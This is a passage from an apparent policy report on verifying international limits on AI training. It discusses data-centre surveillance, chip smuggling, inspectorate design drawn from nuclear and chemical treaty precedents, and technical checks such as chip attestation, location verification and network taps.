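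Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres draw power steadily, but so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart argue that a state could probably set up hundreds of megawatts covertly for a distributed training run, though not easily. They also note that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would hold about ten times as much computing power in five years without becoming easier to see by satellite.

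### What outsiders saw at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of how much satellites can reveal about a large site in a closed country. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, estimates that the site holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips and supplies 170 megawatts to its computers. Analysts followed the construction from land clearing in October 2023. They judged that the first building was running in June 2025, partly because coloured streaks in a satellite image suggested that its cooling fans were turning. By August 2026 two more buildings were running, and the site's estimated capacity had quadrupled.

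The analysts counted and measured the cooling units to estimate how much heat the site could shed, and from that its power. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish report on the work, they estimated 286 megawatts for four buildings, one not yet in use. The site's electrical substation could supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230. These figures are close enough to show that the estimate is roughly right.

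The number of chips is less certain. To estimate it, Epoch AI had to combine the images with company disclosures and assumptions about which chips Huawei had available. It also assumed that about 76 per cent of the racks were in use, a figure reported for the wider district. If all the racks were in use, the buildings would hold about a third more computing power. The dates are uncertain too. One building seemed not to be fully working on 5 March 2026 but was working by 12 May, and a large training run could take little longer than that. No image can show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers.

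Horinger was also easy to find, because Huawei had announced it and the local government had held a ceremony when work began. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one independent check in a wider set of tools. That seems fair, because outsiders could test Huawei's claims about a site they already knew of, which is much easier than finding an unknown one.

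### Chips that leave the records

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China. He said Nvidia itself had complied with American export controls. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. Nvidia sells chips to server makers, which sell the servers to others, and the chips go missing several sales later.

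Much of the Senate Banking Committee's questioning of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre operator based in Singapore. Nvidia's general counsel stopped sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections of some shipments were blocked. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating. Senator Elizabeth Warren recalled that Huang had claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, and said that some had reportedly turned up in Shanghai (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). House members who had questioned the general counsel a day earlier also doubted the rigour of Nvidia's controls, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

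Nvidia deals directly with its first buyers and is legally required to comply with export controls, yet it still lost track of some chips. An international verifier who started from Nvidia's sales records would have the same gaps. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that states might stockpile chips before an agreement takes effect, or refuse to let anyone track the ones in military data centres. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia is now introducing tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. This may help with future sales, but it would not by itself recover chips that have already disappeared.

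Developers can get undeclared computing power by renting chips abroad as well as by smuggling them. The committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers use advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. A verifier could know where those chips are without knowing whose model they are training. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs something like a "know your customer" rule, requiring cloud companies to identify the people renting their chips.

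### People who know

Exiles and defectors exposed important parts of the Iranian and Iraqi programmes, and large AI projects also involve many people who could talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding the staff who build and maintain the data centres. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would do so. For a team of 30, the chance would be 26 per cent. The assumption of independence is generous, since a state could select loyal people and watch them closely. Teams may also shrink as AI does more of the work.

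One proposal is a formal whistleblower programme in which employees could confidentially see what their employer had declared and regularly meet verifiers in person. Regular meetings would make it harder for a government to silence someone unnoticed. Verifiers could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. Both methods need little new technology and could start early, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Both also depend on the cooperation of the inspected state, which may have something to hide.

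National intelligence agencies can work without that cooperation, through informants, intercepted communications and hacking. The paper notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, but it advises against giving an international body its own spies, because states would fear them. The United States and China could monitor each other, but smaller countries would have to trust one of them. After the false claims about Iraq, some would want independent proof before acting on an accusation.

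A network tap or security feature on a known chip cannot reveal an undeclared data centre, since it produces evidence only about the hardware it is attached to. It can show that a declared data centre did what its owner reported, but not whether the owner has another. A partial exception is a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a new licence. If the lock resisted tampering, such chips would be useless in a hidden data centre even if nobody found it. But chips already in use would mostly lack such a lock, and someone would still have to find them.

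## Using an existing inspectorate or founding a new one

Inspectors need a legal right to enter a site and an organisation that pays them and decides where they go. In past treaties, that organisation has been each party's own government (party-on-party inspection), a body the treaty created (treaty-made inspection) or a body that already existed (delegated inspection). An agreement on AI training could use any of these arrangements, and the choice affects how soon inspections could begin and who could block them.

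### What past treaties chose

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper from a two-day research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for patterns in a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. The database is at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other 95 per cent of the time and use inspectors from an international institution 4.9 per cent of the time. In multilateral treaties, the institutional share is 47.4 per cent.

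They explain that two states can manage inspections of each other, but a large group would struggle to coordinate them. Two parties form one pair, ten form 45, and 190 form almost 18,000. A neutral secretariat removes that problem, and governments find its conclusions harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

These percentages come from small numbers. They are consistent with 61 bilateral mechanisms, 3 of which use institutional inspectors, and 38 multilateral mechanisms, 18 of which do. Several of the 18 may come from the same treaty, so they may not be independent choices. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms do not use institutional inspectors. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, allows its parties to send their own observers to each other's stations. The counts also show only what negotiators agreed to, so a common arrangement may still have worked badly.

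Two states can also found an institution together. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency, ABACC, to check each other's nuclear material. Its inspectors from each country visit the other's plants, and the IAEA also inspects both countries.

If the United States and China made an AI agreement alone, most precedents would favor having them inspect each other. If dozens of states joined, an institution would be the more usual choice. The percentages don't help in choosing between an existing body and one created by the treaty, because the "institutional" category includes both.

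### Why the nuclear, missile and chemical treaties differ

The IAEA was about ten years old and already inspecting some civilian reactors when governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article III of the treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, gave the inspections to the agency. This was contentious because the members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, had their own inspectors and wanted to keep them. The American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 left the safeguards article blank because the governments could not agree on it. Under the eventual compromise, Euratom kept its inspectors and the IAEA verifies their findings.

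The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly when they banned intermediate-range missiles. They signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, the United States set up an inspection agency the next month, and inspections began in July 1988. Under this arrangement, each side revealed missile secrets only to the other, whereas an international team would have exposed them to officials from other countries.

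According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years under the INF treaty of 1987, watching every departing truck to make sure none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch at a plant in Utah. The START treaty of 1991 also relied on the parties' own inspectors. Both treaties protected national technical means, which are each state's own satellites and sensors, from interference. All ten clauses in the database that forbid such interference come from bilateral treaties.

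Inspection by the treaty parties themselves is quick to set up, but it depends on the two governments continuing to cooperate. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty in this series, in 2023.

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had no suitable inspectorate to use, because the IAEA dealt with atomic energy and no worldwide body inspected chemical plants. The convention also had to cover a large civilian industry, not just weapons stocks. It therefore created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which now has about 100 inspectors. Harack and colleagues note that states held off on the convention until they had solved verification, which took decades.

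### The test ban, where the IAEA was an option

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for choosing between an existing inspectorate and a new one for AI, because its negotiators could have used the IAEA, an existing inspectorate, but chose not to. A 1993 Swedish draft would have had the IAEA coordinate a worldwide monitoring network, ask states about suspicious events, and inspect if their answers did not resolve the matter. Talks began in Geneva in January 1994. The negotiators asked the agency what it could contribute, and Mohamed ElBaradei, later its director general, presented a paper that February.

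Patricia Lewis, a verification specialist, assessed the proposal to have the IAEA verify the test ban in a chapter of *Implementing the Comprehensive Test Ban* (Arnett, 1994). The agency had a building, an administration, experience of monitoring airborne radioactivity, and laboratories that could analyse samples. Its inspectors had done everything from routine visits to work in 30-strong teams in Iraq. Adding to these resources would probably cost less than starting a new organisation, which would leave more money for monitoring.

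But the IAEA had little experience of interpreting seismic data, the main means of detecting underground tests. It was also short of office space. The Swedish plan involved an estimated 100 pages of seismic notifications a day, so the test-ban unit would either stay small and overworked or need new premises. Finding premises had already delayed the OPCW, and avoiding such delays was one reason to use the IAEA.

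Control of the inspectorate was another difficulty. The IAEA is run by a board of 35 states, 13 of which hold seats because they are the most advanced in nuclear technology. Some board members might never join the test ban, and most states that did join would have no seat. The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked despite the same mismatch, but its inspections closely resembled what the IAEA had been doing for a decade.

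By October 1995 only Brazil and Egypt backed Sweden, according to ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), a report from the talks. Supporters of using the IAEA stressed its lower cost and convenience, but accepted that it would need extra resources. Australia had suggested a compromise, a small separate organisation in Vienna that could pay the IAEA for technical and administrative help. The final treaty is close to that proposal. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) describes how the negotiators agreed on an independent organisation, the CTBTO, located alongside the IAEA and able to draw on its expertise.

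After choosing to create a new organisation, the negotiators argued about its decision rules until the end. One proposal would have filled the CTBTO's council with treaty members that also sat on the IAEA's board. Countries without nuclear industries objected that this would put "the foxes in charge of the henhouse", as ACRONYM reported. The council they agreed on has 51 seats divided among six regions.

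The talks nearly failed over how many council votes should be needed to approve an inspection. The United States wanted a simple majority. China feared that the United States and its allies could outvote it, and said it would not sign without a larger majority. They settled on 30 of the 51 votes. According to Johnson, this was the only substantive change to the chair's final draft. The negotiators would have avoided some of this argument by using the IAEA, but they would have had to accept its existing board.

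The CTBTO will not fully exist in law until the test-ban treaty takes effect, which requires ratification by all 44 states named in an annex. Some of them have not ratified it. In the meantime, a Preparatory Commission, which signatories created on 19 November 1996, is building the verification system. NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* lists 187 signatories and 178 ratifications. The monitoring network already operates, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. In 2006, when the network was only 60 per cent complete, about 20 of its stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test.

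An AI agreement could separate the two stages in the same way and start collecting power or network data before every important state had ratified it. It would also do well to avoid a ratification rule that lets any one of 44 countries block inspections indefinitely.

### When the IAEA took on new work

States gave verification of the nuclear test ban to another body, but the IAEA has accepted unfamiliar tasks. In Iraq in 1991, its Action Team had to dismantle a nuclear weapons programme as well as uncover it. The UN Security Council created a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq is therefore a rare case of an established inspectorate and a new one starting at the same time in the same country.

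When the Security Council ordered weapons inspections in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA, an existing agency, started only a few weeks before the newly created UNSCOM. The IAEA sent its first team in mid-May, about six weeks after the resolution, and UNSCOM sent its first chemical weapons team in June. UNSCOM could start quickly because governments lent it experts. Relying on them caused trouble later, when there were reports that the United States had used the inspections to collect intelligence. In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission that employed its own staff.

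In South Africa, the IAEA's new task was to check that a country had given up its bombs. Ordinary safeguards don't require knowledge of weapon design, so the agency added weapons specialists to its team after South Africa disclosed the bombs in 1993. The specialists examined how the bombs had been taken apart, and the IAEA supervised work to make two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable.

These cases show that the IAEA can bring in skills it lacks, which weakens the objection that its present staff know too little about chips. But both tasks concerned nuclear weapons, and the agency had clear authority for each, from the Security Council in Iraq and from the government's invitation in South Africa.

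### What the IAEA would need to inspect data centres

The first requirement is a legal mandate. The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, gives the agency two objectives, which Arnett reproduces. One is to spread the benefits of nuclear technology for peace, health and prosperity. The other is to prevent, as far as it can, any military use of the nuclear help that states receive through it. The Statute also tells the agency to act in line with UN disarmament policies, and Lewis concluded that a ban on nuclear tests would fit its objectives. A limit on AI training is much harder to fit within those objectives. Supporters could point to Article III, under which parties to a bilateral or multilateral arrangement may ask the IAEA to apply safeguards, but opponents would reply that those safeguards concern atomic energy.

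Amending the Statute would settle the argument, but it would be slow. Two-thirds of the members voting at the General Conference must approve an amendment, and two-thirds of all members (about 120 of 180) must then ratify it. The conference approved an amendment to enlarge the board in 1999, but a quarter of a century later it had not taken effect because too few members had ratified it.

The parties to an AI agreement could try to avoid an amendment by asking the board to accept the work under a separate contract and paying the full cost themselves. They would still need the board's consent. Russia has a seat on the board, so it would gain a say in an agreement between the United States and China even without signing it.

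Taiwan, home of the chip maker TSMC, is a further complication. It is not a member of the IAEA, and China would object to any treaty body that admitted it as a state. The IAEA has useful experience here because it has continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities since 1971, when China's seat passed to the government in Beijing. A new inspectorate would have to negotiate a similar arrangement before it could track chips from the factory.

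Money would have to come from outside the agency's frozen budget, and recruiting inspectors may be harder than finding the money. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, about 4 to 37 times as much. Few private employers compete for nuclear and chemical inspectors, but AI companies would want to hire many of the people qualified to inspect them. The OPCW also loses experienced inspectors because it limits staff to seven years of service.

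Founding an agency would not by itself solve the pay problem. The OPCW was a new organisation in the 1990s, and its inspectors now earn about the same as the IAEA's. A new treaty could set higher salaries at an affordable cost. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than a third of what the IAEA spends on nuclear verification. Many inspectors would not need such rare skills anyway, because they would count chips or check seals rather than judge whether training records are genuine.

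The IAEA's leadership would also have to want the job. Rafael Grossi, the director general, told RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, in July 2026 that he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He said algorithms were so complex that it was almost impossible to grasp what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone pretend to manage it all together. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria. He also wanted to work with leading AI companies to secure minimum guarantees, and compared this to the IAEA's work with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company.

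Grossi's quoted remarks do not go as far as the interview's headline, which presented him as opposing global control of AI. He did not discuss whether the IAEA should inspect data centres. He was criticising the general governance of algorithms, and a FLOP limit is narrower than that. A few common criteria, checked with the companies' help, could include such a limit. Still, his remarks suggest that he is not seeking a larger role for his agency in AI.

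### How long a new inspectorate takes

Delegation is attractive mainly because it might save time. The record of start-up times is mixed.

| Inspectors | Founding step | First work | What took longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Agency founded in 1957 | First general safeguards rules in 1961, for small reactors | Rules for all the nuclear material in a country came in the early 1970s, and the Additional Protocol in 1997 |
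| American and Soviet INF inspectors | Treaty signed in December 1987 | Inspections from July 1988 | The two countries had debated on-site inspection for decades |
| OPCW | Convention opened for signature in January 1993 | Inspections from 1997 | Negotiating the convention |
| CTBTO | Preparatory Commission founded in November 1996 | Monitoring network 60 per cent complete by 2006 | On-site inspections have not begun |

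The IAEA was slow partly because its members kept widening its task. If it took on AI, it would already have offices and a procurement system, but it would have to write inspection rules for computing from scratch.

AI also changes much faster than the things these bodies inspect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely hold because the weapons have not changed fundamentally, while AI capabilities advance in cycles of 6 to 24 months. If an inspectorate took four years to write its first rules, developers could change their methods at least twice in that time. This favours letting technical staff revise procedures without a new treaty, whichever organisation employs them.

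### Designs for an AI inspectorate

Most published designs assume a new body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a purpose-built organisation rather than extra AI duties for the IAEA. It would resemble the OPCW, partly because of the OPCW's experience with industry, and would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, as the CTBTO does. Their database supports using an institution for a multilateral treaty, but it offers less support for founding a new one, because they report no comparison between treaties that delegated inspection to an existing body and treaties that created their own. Better reasons for a new body are the differences they list between AI and older weapons, including how quickly AI changes and how hard it is to decide which uses of a general-purpose chip are dangerous.

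MIRI argues more simply that the parties to an AI treaty must create a new body because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. A note to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that the Non-Proliferation Treaty could use the IAEA because it already existed. The draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers.

The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three parts as the OPCW and CTBTO. Each party would have one vote in a conference. An Executive Council of 15 would supervise the work, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members elected by the conference. A technical secretariat would employ the inspectors, with separate divisions for tracking chips, checking their use, and handling tips from governments and whistleblowers.

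A majority of the council could order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If all 15 members voted, eight votes would be enough, so the five permanent members could not block an inspection by themselves. The inspected state would have to grant access within 24 hours, and no state would face more than 20 such visits a year unless the council raised the limit. But the inspected state would have to approve the inspectors. The draft relies on lists approved in advance, and a state that kept rejecting names could leave the agency with nobody to send.

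To keep up with the technology, the director general could change the FLOP limits immediately when delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This would be far quicker than amending the IAEA's Statute, though some governments may not want to let an official change their obligations even for a month.

The timetable in MIRI's draft treaty looks unrealistic. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every party would have to move all its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, and the new agency would monitor the move. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover a great many owners. Even the INF Treaty's inspectors, who worked for existing governments and visited a limited number of missile sites, needed seven months. The OPCW had four years to prepare between its convention's signing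 and entry into force, and MIRI's agency would need a similar period before the 120 days began. MIRI presents the draft as an illustration and says its numbers are guesses.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025, keeps much of the earlier text but changes who is in charge. A "Coalition Technical Body" replaces the earlier agency. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which could later admit other states with significant power or influence over AI development. The report argues that these two countries matter most to any AI agreement and that a small council could adapt the rules more quickly.

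If a council of two decided by majority, as in the earlier draft, each country could veto an inspection of itself. The November report partly addresses this by supporting independent efforts by the United States and China to verify compliance. This would combine an inspectorate created by treaty with checks by the parties, so neither government would have to rely on a body that the other could block. Smaller states would have less protection, because they would have no vote on the council and few means of their own to check the United States and China.

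Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes building an International AI Agency out of existing government institutions. The AI safety institutes that several countries have set up to test advanced models would run joint evaluations, strengthen their international network, agree on safeguards at AI summits and then begin to monitor compliance. Trial inspections of data centres would come only in the fifth and last phase. Belfield expects that building such institutions may take years or decades. An agreement to limit training would need inspections much sooner.

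Belfield's agency would mostly supervise national regulators, who would deal with the companies. Harack and colleagues call this indirect verification, as opposed to direct verification, in which a foreign state or an international body examines the activity itself. They describe two forms of indirect verification. An international body could certify that a country has put the agreed rules into its own law and enforces them, much as international bodies do for civil aviation and shipping. Or states could send groups of experts to review each other's systems, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for rules against money laundering.

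States usually prefer direct verification when they are checking others, because the information is more reliable, but tend to prefer indirect verification when they are being checked, because they can disclose their most valuable secrets only to a national regulator. In a reciprocal agreement, each government both checks and is checked. Indirect verification alone looks too weak for a limit on training compute between rivals, since the regulator would work for the government under suspicion. The regulator could still handle routine paperwork, with international inspectors testing samples of it.

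Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable, but they think one is most useful when three or more states must follow a complicated procedure together. Two governments could manage with their own inspectors and a joint committee to settle disputes.

Countries without leading AI companies could still supply some of the people and experience. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an Australian article from September 2026, argues that a country with such companies might go easy on them or use inspections to spy on their rivals. Australia has neither incentive, though the article concedes that China would see it as less than neutral because of its alliance with the United States. One national body can serve three separate treaties, as Australia's safeguards office already does in handling the country's nuclear, chemical and test-ban obligations. The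 article recommends that this office plan a research programme with Australia's AI Safety Institute rather than verify AI agreements itself, because the office has no AI remit and the institute has no explicit role in verification.

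## Technical safeguards for AI chips and data centres

No organisation's inspectors can tell from a chip count how the chips were used between visits. Technical safeguards could provide evidence of that use.

To compare them, suppose again that a state declares a training run of 20,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

### What a chip can prove about itself

Nvidia's H100 already has security features that protect cloud customers, and a verifier could use some of them. The simplest is secure boot. Nvidia signs each version of the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) with a secret key. When the chip starts, it checks the signature against keys that Nvidia fused into the silicon at the factory, and it won't load firmware that fails. A verifier who trusts this process knows that the chip is running Nvidia's firmware. But secure boot doesn't restrict what the owner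 does next, so the owner could still use a chip that passes to train a banned model.

Attestation lets a verifier in another country check a chip's firmware and settings. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a report that includes the number, which shows that the report is new, and signs the report with a key that no other chip has. The verifier then compares the report with a list of approved versions. NVIDIA sells such a check as part of its Fleet Intelligence software. The signed report covers the chip's firmware and security mode but not its location, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips by mobile-phone signals.

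Confidential computing comes closer to checking what a chip computes. The chip sets aside a protected area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or change, and it can issue a signed report identifying the program running there. If both sides had approved a training program that counts its own operations, a developer could in principle prove that a run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that verifying workloads in such detail is not yet possible unless the verifier sees the customer's code or data. It also notes that researchers have repeatedly broken similar protected areas in ordinary processors.

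Confidential computing is also hard to use at scale. The studies behind that paper describe it on a single AI chip, with support for several chips promised for a later generation. Even if it covered a whole eight-chip server, the verifier would have to link reports from 2,500 servers and make sure none was missing.

A chip could also count its own operations. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, but Nvidia built them for finding faults and firmware can access them, so they are weak evidence if a capable state is trying to cheat. One purpose-built design spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and when the allowance runs out, the block disables the circuits it controls. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. Another design puts a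 "guarantee processor" beside the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and passes all data through it. One processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but nobody has published figures on how much it would slow the chip.

On-chip meters like these would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years to develop, by one estimate in the same paper, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, a verifier could rely on them some time between 2032 and 2034. A meter would give only a total, so the verifier would also need a trustworthy record of what the chip was running to tell training from inference.

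### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check combines attestation with a stopwatch. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

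Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of at most 100 km. Suppose an owner declares that a chip is in Malaysia, and it responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds. If the signal travels by fibre, the chip must be within 500 km of the server. Shanghai is about 3,750 km away, so a round trip would take at least 37 milliseconds by fibre, or 25 at the speed of light in a vacuum.

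A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because a chip in the right place can also reply slowly if the network is busy or the route is indirect. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that the method can rule out a chip being further away than its intended buyer.

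Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru from Singapore, or a declared data centre from an undeclared one across the road. Export controls mostly depend on which country a chip is in, but verifying a limit on training requires tying the chip to a particular building.

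The cost of location verification would be trivial compared with the price of the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the firmware at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, citing IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes a lower figure to the same study, under $1 million over several years. Researchers have already tried a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia's own version will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

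Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective but describe several ways to defeat it. Verifiers have to allow for ordinary network delays, and an owner with an unusually fast connection could exploit that allowance. Someone who took over a landmark server could falsify its measurements. The chip also cannot respond while it is in a crate or warehouse, so the check cannot detect diversion between the factory and the data centre.

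The check also assumes that the chip's signing key stays inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract it. They propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. The manufacturer would measure these differences before sale, and trusted servers would later request a repeat measurement and time the chip's reply. In small tests, they re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but that rate may not hold for millions of chips that have aged and run at different temperatures.

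People could do part of this job without new firmware. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy. One computing centre already replaces about nine in every 2,000 chips each year because of faults, so the extra disruption would be small. Visits also work better when inspectors use attestation, because a non-working replica cannot sign a reply. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro hid smuggling by showing inspectors such replicas with genuine-looking labels.

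### Where US chip-location law stands

The main American bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's version does not require location technology. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which includes periodic on-site audits as well as hardware and software. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them.

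*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that the bill would require exported AI chips to have either location tracking or inventory monitoring. As of 5 December 2026, it is close to becoming law. Lawmakers spent November trying to attach it to the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

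The industry has disagreed about whether tracking would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but on 30 November it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence, which can show American auditors where chips are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person. The chips covered are about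 0.5 per cent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

The act would only partly help an international agreement, because it covers chips that leave the United States and would miss those in American data centres and those that Huawei makes in China. But it would give manufacturers a reason to build location checks and test them with real customers. Avellar and Grunewald see this as useful practice for later agreements on AI.

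### One training run under network taps

An engineer can learn more about a chip's work from the data that enters and leaves its cluster than from the chip's location. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from August 2026, describes a way to check that data without letting the verifier see it. The draft's worked example is a customer's request to a finished model. The same steps would apply to the 90-day training run, though some would be harder.

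First, the two sides agree on a perimeter around the chips and make sure that every cable crossing it passes through a tap. For inference, the perimeter could enclose a few hundred chips. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results with each other, so the perimeter would probably have to enclose all 20,000 of them. The two sides could instead tap the cables inside the cluster, but these carry so much data that the taps could record only random samples.

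During the run, training data flows in through the taps, and copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, flow out to storage. At each tap, a glass splitter diverts a little of the light in the cable to a simple device that calculates hashes. A hash is a short code, often 32 bytes, computed from a larger piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can practically find different data with the same hash. The prover keeps the data and the tap sends the verifier only the hashes, so the verifier learns nothing useful about the model.

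The prover may suspect that the tap is sending out secrets along with the hashes. A second splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends, which the prover can compare with its own calculation. The prover also retransmits the signal through its own equipment to remove any message hidden in the timing or the light, and the verifier checks a copy of the retransmitted signal. Both sides have to inspect the splitters and one-way links, which are simple enough to examine under a microscope.

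The prover also writes a manifest listing what the hashes represent. For example, it might identify one group of hashes as the checkpoint at noon on day 41, and the next group as the training data for the following ten minutes. The verifier already holds the hashes by this point, so the prover can no longer change its account.

Later, the verifier picks some of these intervals at random. For each one, the prover loads the starting checkpoint, training data, code and settings into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre. The monitored links are these computers' only connection to the outside. The computers first confirm that the data matches the original hashes, then repeat the ten minutes of training and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

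Cankaya divides this work between two kinds of machine. Fast AI chips, which nobody fully trusts, repeat the training without access to the result the prover reported, so a tampered chip could not copy it. A much simpler device then compares the results. Cankaya wants at least three such setups, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and nothing leaves the room unless the setups agree.

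If the check succeeds, the verifier receives only a confirmation for the hashes it asked about. The check can go wrong in three ways. The prover may fail to produce data that matches a hash, which counts as failing the check outright. The recomputed result may differ from the declared one, because of a false declaration or a technical fault. Or the three setups may disagree, in which case they release no answer. The last two outcomes need an investigation, and the draft does not specify who would run it.

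A successful check shows that a ten-minute interval of training happened as declared. It doesn't rule out other work on the same chips during that interval, and it doesn't cover chips outside the perimeter.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a more detailed design for one part of the system, a gateway on the cable between a data centre and the outside world. This design is also schematic, and it does not address undeclared chips or whether declared work follows the rules.

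### Why training is harder to repeat

Recomputation works best if the same inputs always give exactly the same output. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thousands of chips working together may not always add in the same order. If the checking computers get a different answer, the verifier cannot immediately tell a harmless rounding difference from a false declaration.

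Cankaya considers this problem largely solved for inference. The prover has to record the chip model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests each chip handled together. With these details, other hardware can reproduce the original rounding exactly. Cankaya has shown this for a small language model.

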